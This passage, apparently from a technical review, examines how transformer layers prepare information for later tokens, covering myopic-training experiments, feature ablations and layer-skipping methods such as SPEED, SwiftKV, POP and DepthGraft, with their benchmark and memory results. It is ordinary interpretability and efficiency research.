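They next trained a six-layer model on random games of Othello to predict legal moves from the earlier ones. On some occupied squares, changing the colour of the piece doesn't change which moves are legal next. Earlier studies had found that models like this one represent the whole board. Why would a model keep track of squares that it doesn't need for the next move?

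To find out, Rofin and colleagues trained the model twice, identically. From the first run, they got the direction in the stream that encodes each square. During the second run, they measured how far each part of every update moved the model towards that final encoding. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals, with higher numbers meaning larger contributions.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
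|---|---|---|
| direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero for squares that don't matter yet. Pre-caching contributes something, but circuit sharing probably contributes more. A square that is irrelevant now can affect which moves are legal at another point in the game, and the model uses the same weights at both points. These results come from one model and the 16 central squares.

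### A much larger gap in children's stories

Rofin and colleagues trained small models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and found a far larger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2. The average loss was 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training, a gap of 0.76, which is more than six times the gap in GPT-2. The ordinary model gave the correct token a little over twice as much probability as the myopic model did (as a geometric mean), compared with 1.13 times as much in GPT-2.

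Model size is unlikely to explain the difference. The TinyStories model is smaller than GPT-2 (four layers and a stream of 128 numbers, compared with 12 layers and 768 numbers), and in Pythia the gap grew with size. Text length doesn't explain it either, since both studies used 64-token texts.

One possible reason is that the TinyStories models trained for only 1,000 updates, compared with about 9,000 for GPT-2. The ordinary model may have learned faster, in which case more training might have narrowed the gap. The data could also matter, because children's stories often repeat names, and a model that can't learn induction heads would predict the repeated names less accurately.

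The two versions of myopic training also seem to differ in what later errors can train, which could matter a lot. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the error signal after the model has computed the keys and values of earlier positions. A later error then can't train the key and value matrices through their use on earlier tokens, although it can in Wu and colleagues' version. In Rofin and colleagues' version, the matrices learn only from each position's attention to itself, so training does little to make earlier tokens easy to find. Part of the 0.76 may therefore come from a model that is worse at reading earlier positions rather than from a lack of preparation at those positions. The restriction doesn't disable attention altogether, since myopic models still solved the task of finding the most frequent token.

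Training the same model with both methods would show how much this matters. Until someone does, 0.12 is the better estimate of what a small language model gains from pre-caching, because it comes from longer training and a method that leaves reading intact. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, but a loss measured so early in training doesn't support a claim that strong.

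The comparison of individual features depends less on the size of the gap. Linear decoders identified parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in myopic and ordinary models, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. The only feature that depended on pre-caching was how far into the original story a token came.

### Which features affect later tokens?

Retraining a large model twice would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues used a different measure for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They took about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a state into many features of which only a few are active at a time. They then removed one feature at the position where it was most active and compared the model's predictions with and without it. If $D_j$ is the KL divergence between the two predictions at position *j*, the ratio for a feature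 removed at position *i* is

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i}D_j}{D_i}$$

Suppose removing a feature changes the current prediction by 0.2 bits and the next three by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 bits. Then *Q* is (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02)/0.2 = 0.5. The higher a feature's *Q*, the more it affects later predictions relative to the current one. The experiment measured effects on only the next ten tokens, so it would miss any effect beyond that.

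*Q* values ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. A feature for the article "An" had a *Q* of 0.011, and one for colons and other punctuation had a *Q* of 757. A feature for class and method definitions in program code had the highest value. Features related to code and other formal structure were over-represented at both extremes. Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal tasks need pre-caching because the model has to track structure over many tokens.

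Some of the extreme values of *Q* may simply result from a denominator close to zero. If the next token is almost certain, as it often is in code, removing a feature can barely change the current prediction, so even a modest effect on later tokens produces a very large *Q*.

Rofin and colleagues show that *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only for small changes around the finished model. It doesn't measure what produced a feature over all of training. A feature with a high *Q* could also have arisen through circuit sharing, which the ratio leaves out.

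They used *Q* to test whether pre-caching explains the finding in Pal and colleagues' *Future Lens* that future tokens can be decoded from a model's states. They trained linear maps from a state to tokens up to five places beyond the next one, then checked which features lay closest to the directions the maps used most. Features with a high *Q* tended to lie further from these directions, however many places ahead the token was. So the features most useful for decoding future tokens tend to be those that contribute to the current prediction.

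This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of why future tokens can be decoded from the current state, and correlations between neighbouring words could be enough to make them decodable. Pre-cached features could still be important, because their use may depend on tokens that the model hasn't read yet. For example, "fo" can become "folder" or "food". A linear map from one state doesn't have access to those later tokens, so such a feature would add little to its predictions even if later positions relied heavily on the feature.

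### Preparation and depth

The myopia gaps don't show which layers the preparation happens in. Wu and colleagues blocked later errors in all layers at once, so a gap of 0.12 could come from preparation in the lowest three layers or in all but the last. Monea and colleagues also combined the layers when they measured how strongly errors up to 512 positions ahead affect the weights. The *Q* ratios come only from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, a little above the middle. They show that some features in that layer affect later tokens, but not whether such features become rarer in higher layers.

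The closest thing to a layer-by-layer result comes from Othello. At every layer, linear decoders were more accurate on squares that affect the next move than on other squares, and the gap grew with depth. Rofin and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the deepest layers follow the direct signal more closely. That would fit the skipping experiments, in which upper layers contribute mostly to the current prediction.

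The fit is loose, however. The difference could grow because upper layers strengthen the squares that matter now, erase the others, or do both. Decoding a square from a layer also doesn't show whether later positions read it from there. Finally, the difference grows over just six layers of a model that predicts moves in a game, which is weak evidence about a shift halfway up an 80-layer language model.

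Rofin and colleagues compared the parts of the gradient layer by layer in the TinyStories models. For grammatical features, the direct part was larger in all four layers. For position in the story, the direct part was larger in layers 1 and 4, and the pre-cached part was larger in layers 2 and 3. The layer 4 result follows from the architecture. The result for layers 2 and 3 is a finding about training, but it concerns one feature in a very small model.

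A more direct test would make only part of a model myopic, by training the layers above a chosen layer without the errors from later tokens and training the rest as usual. If upper layers learn almost nothing for the sake of later tokens, doing this to the upper half should barely raise the loss.

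## Can upper-layer processing of the prompt be left out in practice?

If later positions make little use of what the upper layers add at earlier positions, a model should be able to answer questions about a prompt that those layers never processed. Engineers have tested this on standard benchmarks, mainly because processing long prompts takes a lot of computation.

Some of their methods stop the upper layers from adding anything at prompt positions, but later tokens can still read the prompt in those layers, using states from lower ones. This removes only late writing. Other methods hide the prompt from the upper layers completely, which removes late reading as well. The layer-skipping results predict only that a model can do without late writing.

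### What a long prompt costs

The user sees the first word of an answer only after prefill has run the whole prompt through every layer. During decode, each layer rereads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens for every new token.

We can count the memory this takes in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Groups of four attention heads share their keys and values, so for each token a layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers, with two bytes per number:

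$$2\times 8\times 128\times 2=4{,}096\ \text{bytes per token and layer}$$

For a prompt of 131,072 tokens (usually written 128K), the cache takes

$$4{,}096\times 32\times 131{,}072\ \text{bytes}=16\ \text{GiB}$$

or about 17 billion bytes. If prompt tokens stop at layer 24, the 32 becomes 24 and the cache shrinks to 12 GiB. The arithmetic of prefill also falls by about a quarter.

*BellowsKV* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a similar figure of 16.8 GB for the full cache, slightly more than the model's weights. A server loads the weights once for all its users but needs a separate cache for each text. Eight texts of this length therefore need 134 GB of cache but only 16 GB of weights.

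### Hiding the prompt from the upper layers

SPEED, the method in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, removes both late writing and late reading of the prompt. Prompt tokens go through layers 1 to *K* and stop. Generated tokens go through all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but above layer *K* they can attend only to themselves and to earlier generated tokens. Suppose the prompt is "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model has produced "New", and *K* is 24. The column of "New" can then read "Garden" only in layers 1 to 24.

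The researchers trained the base model on 178,502 instruction-following examples, with the cut already in place. They gave a full-depth model the same training for comparison. The table shows scores on 11 benchmarks. In the last four columns, the model keeps the first token of the text at full depth.

| Prompt stops at layer | Average, first token cut too | Average | Reasoning | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
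| 32 (no cut) | – | 51.4 | 57.8 | 46.6 | 74.6 |
| 28 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 | 75.2 |
| 24 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 45.3 | 75.4 |
| 20 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 56.1 | 42.9 | 75.5 |
| 16 | 44.3 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 40.6 | 71.0 |

With a cut at layer 24, the model loses 0.2 points on average, too little to distinguish from chance variation between training runs.

The first token is a contentless marker, the same one that Mamidanna and colleagues had to leave visible in their arithmetic experiments. Its states are the same whatever the prompt is about, so keeping it gives the upper layers no information about the prompt. It matters most at the start of an answer, when the model has few generated tokens to attend to. When the model was cut at layer 24, 2.1% of its answers ended in a repeating loop without the marker and 0.7% with it, compared with 0.4% for the full-depth model. On PopQA, a set of factual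 questions, keeping the marker reduced loops from 10.3% to none and raised the score from 18.3 to 27.2. So most of the loss from removing the marker is unrelated to the content of the prompt.

For a 128K prompt, the cut at layer 24 reduced the wait for the first token from 22.9 to 17.2 seconds and the time for each later token from 47.0 to 38.6 milliseconds. These times fell by 25% and 18%, and the paper reports the equivalent increases in speed, 33% and 22%. The cache shrank from 16.0 to 12.0 GiB, matching the count above. With prompts of 32K tokens or fewer, generation was no faster, because reading the cache wasn't yet the bottleneck.

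The method no longer works well with a cut at layer 16. Maths scores fall by six points and reasoning scores by almost 14. The reasoning loss comes mostly from DROP, a test of answering questions about a paragraph, where the score drops from 51.7 to 35.9. A cut at layer 16 also stops generated tokens from reading the prompt in the upper half, which other experiments had already found some tasks need. The lower scores therefore may not contradict the layer-skipping results, which put the shift at about layer 16 in the same model.

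The researchers also measured where generated tokens in the full-depth model attend to the prompt. For every type of task except code, attention was most selective (concentrated on the fewest prompt tokens) at layers 13 to 15. A cut at layer 16 leaves very few layers after these in which the model can retrieve information from the prompt. For code, attention was most selective at layer 3, which may be why code scores hardly fall. These are correlations between attention patterns and scores, and the researchers don't treat them as evidence of what each layer does.

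The strongest evidence that attention in the upper layers still matters is that the average score fell from 51.2 to 47.2 when generated tokens above layer 24 could attend only to themselves and the first token. Scores fell in every category, most of all in knowledge, from 46.0 to 40.6. When the restriction began above layer 28, the average fell from 51.3 to 50.0. Blocking attention between generated tokens in the top quarter of the layers therefore did far more harm than hiding the whole prompt from those tokens.

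Either the missing reading or the missing writing could be responsible. Late reading may matter most for the words just written, because the model has to continue them grammatically and without repeating itself. It's also possible that SPEED creates the dependence on upper-layer attention to generated tokens. When the upper layers can't attend to the prompt, they can only get information about it from those tokens and from what the current column has already collected. The 47.2 therefore shows that this attention is useful in a model trained with SPEED, but an ordinary model might depend on it less.

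### What retraining changes

If a model performs well after training with a cut, it doesn't need the upper-layer prompt states, but the original model may still have used them. The researchers also applied the cut to their full-depth model without retraining it. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and the score for finding one inserted item in a long text.

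| Model | HotpotQA | Finding an inserted item |
|---|---|---|
| full depth | 55.4 | 93.3 |
| cut at layer 28, no retraining | 55.3 | 93.2 |
| cut at layer 24, no retraining | 37.5 | 80.6 |
| cut at layer 24, trained with the cut | 55.4 | 94.7 |
| cut at layer 16, trained with the cut | 29.1 | 44.2 |

The full-depth model hardly used the prompt's keys and values in the top four layers for these tasks, although its score for summarising news articles fell from 24.7 to 20.8. It clearly used those in the four layers below, but training with the cut removed that dependence. The two trained models in the table kept the first token at full depth, while the untrained ones apparently did not, which may explain part of the difference at layer 24.

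Training can compensate for even deeper cuts if it resembles the test. The researchers made small adjustments to the weights of Meta's instruction-following version of the model, using only HotpotQA examples. With the prompt cut at layer 16, this model scored 55.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 60.8 for a full-depth model trained on the same examples. On Natural Questions, which was not in the training data, it scored 39.2, compared with 48.5 for the full-depth model. The lowest usable cut therefore depends on the training as well as the original model.

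### Letting the upper layers read unfinished states

Qiao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SwiftKV*, introduced a milder change, which removes late writing but keeps late reading. Prompt tokens stop after layer *l*, and the model computes the keys and values for every higher layer *j* from the state they have reached:

$$k_i^{j}=W_K^{j}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{l}),\qquad v_i^{j}=W_V^{j}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{l})\qquad\text{for all } j>l$$

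Generated tokens go through all the layers, and so does the last prompt token, because the model uses it to predict the first token of the answer.

Computing only the keys and values in the upper half of the layers saves nearly as much computation as leaving those layers out entirely. In Llama 3.1 70B, processing a prompt token takes about 302 billion operations, including only 2.6 billion for keys and values. Skipping the other operations in the upper half reduces the total to 154 billion. The cache stays the same size unless layers also share keys and values.

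Qiao and colleagues then trained only the query, key and value matrices of the upper layers, less than 10% of the weights, to reproduce the original model's output. For Llama 3.1 8B this took three hours on eight GPUs. The average score fell from 73.7 to 73.6 when prompt tokens skipped a quarter of the layers, to 72.7 when they skipped half, and to 66.1 when they skipped 62.5%.

The middle figure can be roughly compared with SPEED's result at layer 16, since both methods stop processing the prompt halfway up the same kind of model, though the studies trained their models differently. Three tests appear in both studies. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, SwiftKV lost 0.6 points and SPEED lost 3.8. On the GSM8K maths problems, they lost 3.1 and 4.8. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, SwiftKV's score hardly changed and SPEED's rose by 3.3 points. SPEED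 gained about as much with every other cut, so the depth of the cut doesn't explain the rise. The first two tests suggest that SPEED does badly at half depth partly because it fails to read the prompt properly.

Skipping layers hurt Qwen 2.5 14B more. It lost 1.1 points when prompt tokens skipped a quarter of the layers and 7.4 when they skipped half. Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because the model's states change more between 50% and 75% of its depth. The result also fits the earlier signs that Qwen models use their context through more layers than Llama models do.

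SwiftKV retrains the upper layers, so it has the same limitation as evidence about ordinary models. *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the same change without retraining. In effect, it applies Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's freezing experiment to full benchmarks.

To choose which layers to skip, they multiplied everything a layer adds by a number *g*, which is normally 1, with one *g* for prompt positions and another for generated ones. Setting *g* to 0 skips the layer. The resulting change in the loss $\mathcal L$ is approximately

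$$\mathcal L_{g=0}-\mathcal L_{g=1}\approx-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g}+\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L}{\partial g^2}$$

If the model itself generated the test answers, the first derivative averages to zero, and the second derivative has the same average as the square of the first. One can therefore rank the layers by the average of $(\partial\mathcal L/\partial g)^2$ without skipping each one in turn.

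For the top layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-VL-8B (a text-and-image model), this measure approached zero at prompt positions and was very high at generated positions. Some of the contrast follows from the architecture, since no later computation can use what the last layer adds at a prompt position. The measure also describes tiny changes to a layer, so it may not predict the effect of removing one, which is a large change.

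The benchmark results don't depend on that approximation. Skipping the last 10 of Llama's 32 layers for the prompt lowered its average benchmark score from 70.2 to 68.5, and its GSM8K score from 79.7 to 77.3. He and colleagues also varied the share of layers skipped for the prompt in Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Share of layers skipped for the prompt | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 20% | 83.1 | 65.5 |
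| 25% | 82.3 | 65.8 |
| 33% | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| 40% | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| 50% | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| 60% | 38.5 | 5.5 |

This is some of the best evidence that an unmodified model makes little use of late writing, because it covers whole benchmarks and long answers. It also shows that how early prompt processing can stop depends on the task. When processing stops at half depth, the model still solves almost as many maths problems, but its score on questions about documents falls by nearly half. The freezing experiments showed a similar difference between recalling a capital city and finding an answer in a paragraph.

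POP's standard version skips the upper third of the layers at every prompt token except the last, which lowers the HotpotQA score by only 2.4 points. When He and colleagues made the last token skip those layers too, the score fell from 63.1 to 11.5. On this task, the upper layers therefore matter far more at the last position, where the model has to make a prediction, than at the thousands of positions before it. The GSM8K score fell only from 80.2 to 77.3, probably because the first word of a worked solution is easy to guess, while the first word of a HotpotQA answer is often the answer itself.

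He and colleagues also tried leaving out the prompt's keys and values in the skipped layers, as SPEED does. Scores fell to 2.1 on GSM8K and 1.2 on HotpotQA. They conclude that these keys and values are indispensable, but they also removed the first token's, and SPEED shows how much harm that can do. The drop therefore doesn't show how much the model needed the rest of the prompt's keys and values in those layers.

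He et al. examined why the model tolerates keys and values from the wrong layer by comparing POP with the full model in layers 25 to 36. The cosine similarity of the stored values fell as low as 0.46, so the skipped layers would have changed the prompt's states considerably. But the similarity of the attention output at generated positions stayed above 0.96. They think that averaging over many tokens smooths out the errors. The upper heads may also give the prompt little weight. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* found this in Llama 3.1 8B, where attention to the prompt was strong in the middle layers and much weaker above them. Under either explanation, the upper layers do change the states at prompt positions, but those changes barely affect what later positions receive.

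It matters that POP and SwiftKV compute new keys and values from the state they reuse, because each layer applies its own matrices and two layers can turn the same state into unrelated keys. Zhang and Chen found that neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B have similar states, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.87, but that the similarity is close to zero for both their keys and their values. If a model hasn't trained for it, giving one layer another layer's keys seriously harms the model's performance, even when the two layers are neighbours.

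In *FastKV*, Jo, Song and colleagues (2025) run the whole prompt through about the first half of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Only the 20% of tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most continue through the remaining layers. The researchers drop the other tokens at the middle because the set of important tokens keeps changing in the lower layers and becomes fairly stable after layer 15.

FastKV also deletes much of the cache, so it is fair to compare it with SnapKV, which keeps a cache of the same size but runs every token through all the layers. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, FastKV scored less than half a point below SnapKV. On RULER, a harder test of long texts, FastKV scored 75.6, SnapKV 73.6 and the full model 86.0. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the smaller cache, not from skipping the upper layers for 80% of the tokens. The result doesn't rule out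 useful late writing at the other 20%, where we would most expect it.

### Building models without late writing

A model trained from scratch never gets the chance to depend on late writing if its design prevents it. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthGraft*, built such models. Their largest has 28 layers and 16 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. The top nine layers compute no keys or values of their own. They blend those of two lower layers:

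$$k_i^{l}=a_1\odot k_i^{l-18}+a_2\odot k_i^{l-9},\qquad v_i^{l}=b_1\odot v_i^{l-18}+b_2\odot v_i^{l-9}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each number in the vector by its own learned weight. Layer 20, for example, blends the keys of layers 2 and 11, and layer 28 blends those of layers 10 and 19. Since layer 19 computes its keys from the output of layer 18, nothing that layers 19 to 28 add can reach a later position through attention. This holds for generated tokens as well as the prompt, unlike in POP and SwiftKV.

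A model with this design averaged 47.0 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 43.4 for a standard model with the same training. Smaller versions also improved, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. With a 128K-token prompt, the wait for the first token fell from 2.66 to 1.89 seconds.

The improvement seems to come mostly from training, not from freeing the top layers from preparing information for later positions. In a simpler variant, the top nine layers copied the keys and values of the lowest group of layers. When Qin and colleagues blocked the training signal from the top layers to those copied keys and values, the average on seven of the benchmarks was 42.9, about the same as the standard model's 42.4. When they allowed the signal, the average rose to 45.3. The top layers prepared nothing for later positions in either case, so removing that work can account for only about half a point.

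Other ways of sharing keys and values gave mixed results on the same seven benchmarks. YOCO, in which all the top layers reuse the keys and values of one middle layer, scored 43.3. Sharing within groups of three neighbouring layers throughout the model scored 38.1. Qin and colleagues attribute that low score to the similarity of neighbouring layers, which makes the extra training signal redundant. The shift suggests another explanation, since this kind of sharing also restricts the lower layers, where later positions need new information. But it also removes about twice as much of the cache as the other designs, which alone could explain the low score.

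These results help interpret SPEED's fall to 47.2 when generated tokens could not attend to one another in the upper layers. DepthGraft also prevents late writing at generated positions, but its top layers can still read, and it performs well. SPEED's drop therefore probably comes more from the missing reading than from the missing writing. This evidence is indirect, because a model trained with ordinary attention may have come to rely on late writing, which DepthGraft could never do.

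Developers of large models have also begun to share keys and values between layers. Qin and colleagues give DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HySparse2 as examples. The use of sharing in these models shows that the savings can be worthwhile at scale. A developer would have to train the same model without sharing to find out how much sharing reduces quality.

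## Why does the shift arise, and are the upper layers wasted?

Qin and colleagues built models whose top layers cannot write anything for later positions, and these models did at least as well as standard ones. Most upper layers in standard models also write little for later positions, although they could. Researchers have looked for the cause in the architecture, the growth of the residual stream and the training objective. Each explains part of the pattern, but none has been shown to produce the sharp change in Llama 3.1 70B.

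### Fewer readers, but no sudden drop

In an 80-layer model, 40 layers at later positions can read what layer 40 writes, and 39 can read what layer 41 writes. The training signal from errors at later positions travels back along the same routes, so it also weakens with depth. If a layer's usefulness to later positions were proportional to the number of layers that can read its output, it would fall by the same small amount at every layer, and nothing would distinguish the middle of the model.

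A gradual change in incentives can still produce a sharp boundary. Suppose that writing for later positions improves later predictions by 1 unit at layer 1, that this benefit falls linearly to 0 at layer 80, and that such writing worsens the current prediction by 0.5 units at every layer. Training would then lead layers up to about 40 to write for later positions, and the rest to work on the current prediction alone. This mechanism is possible, but no experiment has tested it.

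The number of readers alone can't determine the boundary. The models that Kapl and colleagues grew during training have as many layers as their ordinary model, but the grown models' higher layers affect later positions more.

### The residual stream grows

Layers only ever add to the residual stream, so it tends to get longer as it moves up the column. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the expected squared length after *l* layers is

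$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{l}\rVert_2^2=l$$

The stream is then about 4 units long after 16 layers and 8 units long after 64. A new addition of length 1, at right angles to the stream, turns it by 14 degrees after 16 layers and by 7 degrees after 64. Higher layers normalise their input, so what they compute depends on the stream's direction and not its length. The later addition therefore affects their computation less.

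Growth is also consistent with the contrast between current and later predictions. In this estimate, layer 60 makes up as large a share of the final state as layer 10, but layer 60 has less effect on the layers through which it could influence later positions.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, make growth the centre of their explanation for why many deep layers seem ineffective. If *f* is what a layer adds, the derivative of the layer's output with respect to its input is

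$$\frac{\partial h^{l}}{\partial h^{l-1}}=I+\frac{\partial f\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{l-1})\big)}{\partial h^{l-1}}$$

The identity matrix *I* passes every change in the input on unaltered. The other term is the change in what the layer adds, and it shrinks as the residual stream vector gets longer, because normalisation divides by that length. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that this derivative came close to the identity matrix in deep layers. Their mathematical argument is less conclusive, because it allows the squared length to grow anywhere between linearly and exponentially with depth, and it implies near-identity layers only towards the exponential end.

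Their best evidence comes from two models with 130 million parameters that differ only in where they normalise. One uses the usual pre-normalisation, and the other uses post-normalisation, which rescales the residual stream itself after each addition. Removing deep layers did little harm to the pre-normalisation model but considerable harm to the post-normalisation model, which could lose early layers with little harm instead.

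We can see why with the same kind of estimate. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 1 gives a length of √2, and rescaling to length 1 then divides everything by √2. After ten such steps, the stream's original contents have shrunk to 1/32 of their size. Recent additions therefore dominate, whereas in a pre-normalised model all additions keep their sizes.

So normalisation clearly affects which layers a model can lose, but it explains the position of the shift less well. By the estimate above, the relative size of an addition falls only from 0.160 at layer 40 to 0.158 at layer 41, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured a sharp drop around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

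A model could also compensate for growth by making larger additions in its upper layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, discourages this. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* varied weight decay in models with 1.2 billion parameters. The paper's causal score is the average relative change in higher layers' contributions when one layer is skipped, adjusted for the number of layers. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

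| Weight decay | Perplexity | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 0.20 |

Layers affected one another most at a moderate weight decay setting. If weight decay were to blame, they should have done so when it was switched off. The paper's explanation is that weight decay also slows the growth of the stream. Models can also compensate through the learned scale that the normalisation step usually has. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that large outputs come from this scale. The causal score includes effects within a column, so the table doesn't show what happened at later positions.

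Sun and colleagues proposed a remedy, LayerNorm scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer *l* by $1/\sqrt{l}$. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance of the last layer's output reached 175 with standard training and about 25 with scaling. Scaling also lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model and loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in a 7-billion-parameter model.

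Kapl and colleagues tried the same remedy on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Loss was 1.97 with scaling and 1.96 without it, and accuracy on maths word problems was 11.0% with scaling and 13.8% without. They trained on 400 billion tokens, while Sun and colleagues trained their billion-parameter model on 9 billion and their largest model on 20 billion, so the benefit may fade with longer training.

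Scaling restrains growth, but it lowered the depth score in both model sizes that Kapl and colleagues tested. If growth were the main cause of the shift, restraining it should have raised the score. Growth probably helps explain why upper layers depend so little on one another, but something else must determine where the shift occurs.

### Predicting tokens that nobody could predict

Ordinary training requires the model to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary at every position, even where the text is unpredictable. For example, nothing before the 7 in "What is 7 times 8?" indicates which number will come, though the full question determines the answer. Csordás and colleagues wondered whether modelling such uncertainty takes up layers that could do other work.

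One experiment used models with 244 million parameters, trained on generated arithmetic problems from the DeepMind Math dataset. Some models learned to predict both the question and the answer, and others only the answer. In the answer-only models, question positions aren't trained to predict the next token. Their computation is trained only by prediction errors at later positions, so anything useful it learns must help with the answer.

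They also compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts universal transformer that shares weights across layers. A procedure that MoEUT learns in a low layer is also available in higher layers, whereas a standard transformer has to learn it again there. The table gives accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

| Architecture | Trained on question and answer | Trained on answer only |
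|---|---|---|
| standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Csordás and colleagues then erased the states of individual tokens to see up to which layer the answer still depended on them. Models trained only on the answer used more of their layers. MoEUT used more of its layers even when it was also trained to predict the question, although the effect was stronger when it wasn't. Both the training objective and the architecture therefore seem to affect how many layers a model uses.

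Using more layers didn't guarantee better answers. With training on the question, MoEUT used its depth more fully than the standard model but scored five points lower. The evidence about depth is weaker than the evidence about scores, since it comes from inspecting heat maps for four examples in individual models.

The training objective may matter mainly while a model first learns. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, restricting the loss to the answers had no visible effect on how deep into its layers the model processed the question.

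The shift does not require next-token prediction. *From Words to Amino Acids* found that late layers also have weak effects on other positions in protein models that fill in hidden amino acids. These models also have to produce a full distribution, but only for the hidden positions. The upper layers have no prediction to make at a visible amino acid, so one might expect them to affect other positions more there.

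Shared weights could explain why they don't. The same layer runs at hidden and visible positions, so if training specialises it in turning states into predictions, it will do much the same everywhere. Removing the loss on the question in DeepMind Math should then help little, because the upper layers still have to predict the answers. Yet the models did change, which may be because small models that learn only arithmetic have more freedom to adapt than large ones that learn a whole language or protein database.

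### Letting later positions read the top

Changing which layers can read from which others tests the role of the architecture more directly. Wu and Tu (2024), in *Layer-Condensed KV Cache for Efficient Inference of Large Language Models*, made most layers read only the top layer's keys and values at earlier positions. In "Madison Square Garden is located in", a low layer at "in" could then use what almost all the layers at "Garden" had computed. They did this to save memory, since the cache then holds keys and values for only a few layers.

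A position can't read its own top layer before computing it, so in this design no position attends to itself in the altered layers. Wu and Tu also kept a few ordinary layers, half at the bottom and half at the top. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

| Design | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven commonsense tests |
|---|---|---|
| standard transformer | 9.219 | 46.65 |
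| 2 ordinary layers, the rest read the top | 9.746 | 45.45 |
| 10 ordinary layers, the rest read the top | 9.265 | 46.84 |

States near the top can therefore supply most of the information needed at later positions while also producing the current prediction. The version with two ordinary layers has a loss about 0.056 higher than the standard model's, possibly because the same state has to serve both purposes. But the layers also lose access to what lower layers record about earlier tokens, and Wu and Tu suspect that this matters, since lower layers tend to hold more information about syntax.

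Training may also account for some of the difference. Each position depends on the finished state of the one before it, so exact training would have to process a text one token at a time. Wu and Tu instead ran nine passes, each processing all the tokens in parallel, and backpropagated through only the last two. Even so, training took about three times as long as for a standard model.

Qin and colleagues took the opposite approach and stopped the top layers from passing any information to later positions, which also worked well. Transformers can evidently learn to predict text under either arrangement. Standard models learn the shift in training, but the task does not require it.

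Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, asked how much depth a model needs if the computation at each token can continue from where the previous token's finished. They fed the final state at each position into the first layer at the next position, and kept attention. For a fixed amount of computation per token, they varied the number of layers, the number of parallel blocks in each layer, and the width of those blocks.

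A two-layer recurrent model reached a loss of about 3.51 on about a billion tokens of web text with the smallest budget. The best model without recurrence needed 16 layers to match it. With other budgets and context lengths, recurrent models did best with two or four layers, while models without recurrence kept improving up to 16 or 32.

They found a similar pattern in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. With the smallest budget, the best recurrent agent had four layers and outscored the best non-recurrent agent, which had eight. They also decoded planned moves from the states of two larger recurrent agents, one with two layers and one with four. The two-layer agent's plans were less complete at first but caught up over the next few moves, so it seems to have spread its planning over several steps.

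This suggests that some of the depth in a standard transformer makes up for the missing route from the top of one column to the bottom of the next. The result could have other causes. The carried state could hold information from before the attention window, which was only 128 tokens in the smallest comparison, although the pattern was the same with 1,024. Deep recurrent models are also hard to train, as Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge, so more layers might have helped with a better training method. They also didn't skip layers or erase states, so the experiment shows how many layers such a model needs, but not which ones later positions rely on.

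### Would a model do as well without its upper layers?

Csordás and colleagues argue that it "seems wasteful" for a model to spend half its capacity on matching a distribution, because most practical tasks depend only on the few most likely tokens. They think the upper layers would be better used to combine information into new results.

Exact probabilities matter more than this argument implies when a program samples tokens according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives acceptable tokens a combined probability of 0.99 at every step, the chance of generating 100 tokens without a bad one is 37%. If the upper layers raise that probability to 0.999, the chance rises to 90%, even though the most likely token at each step may be the same.

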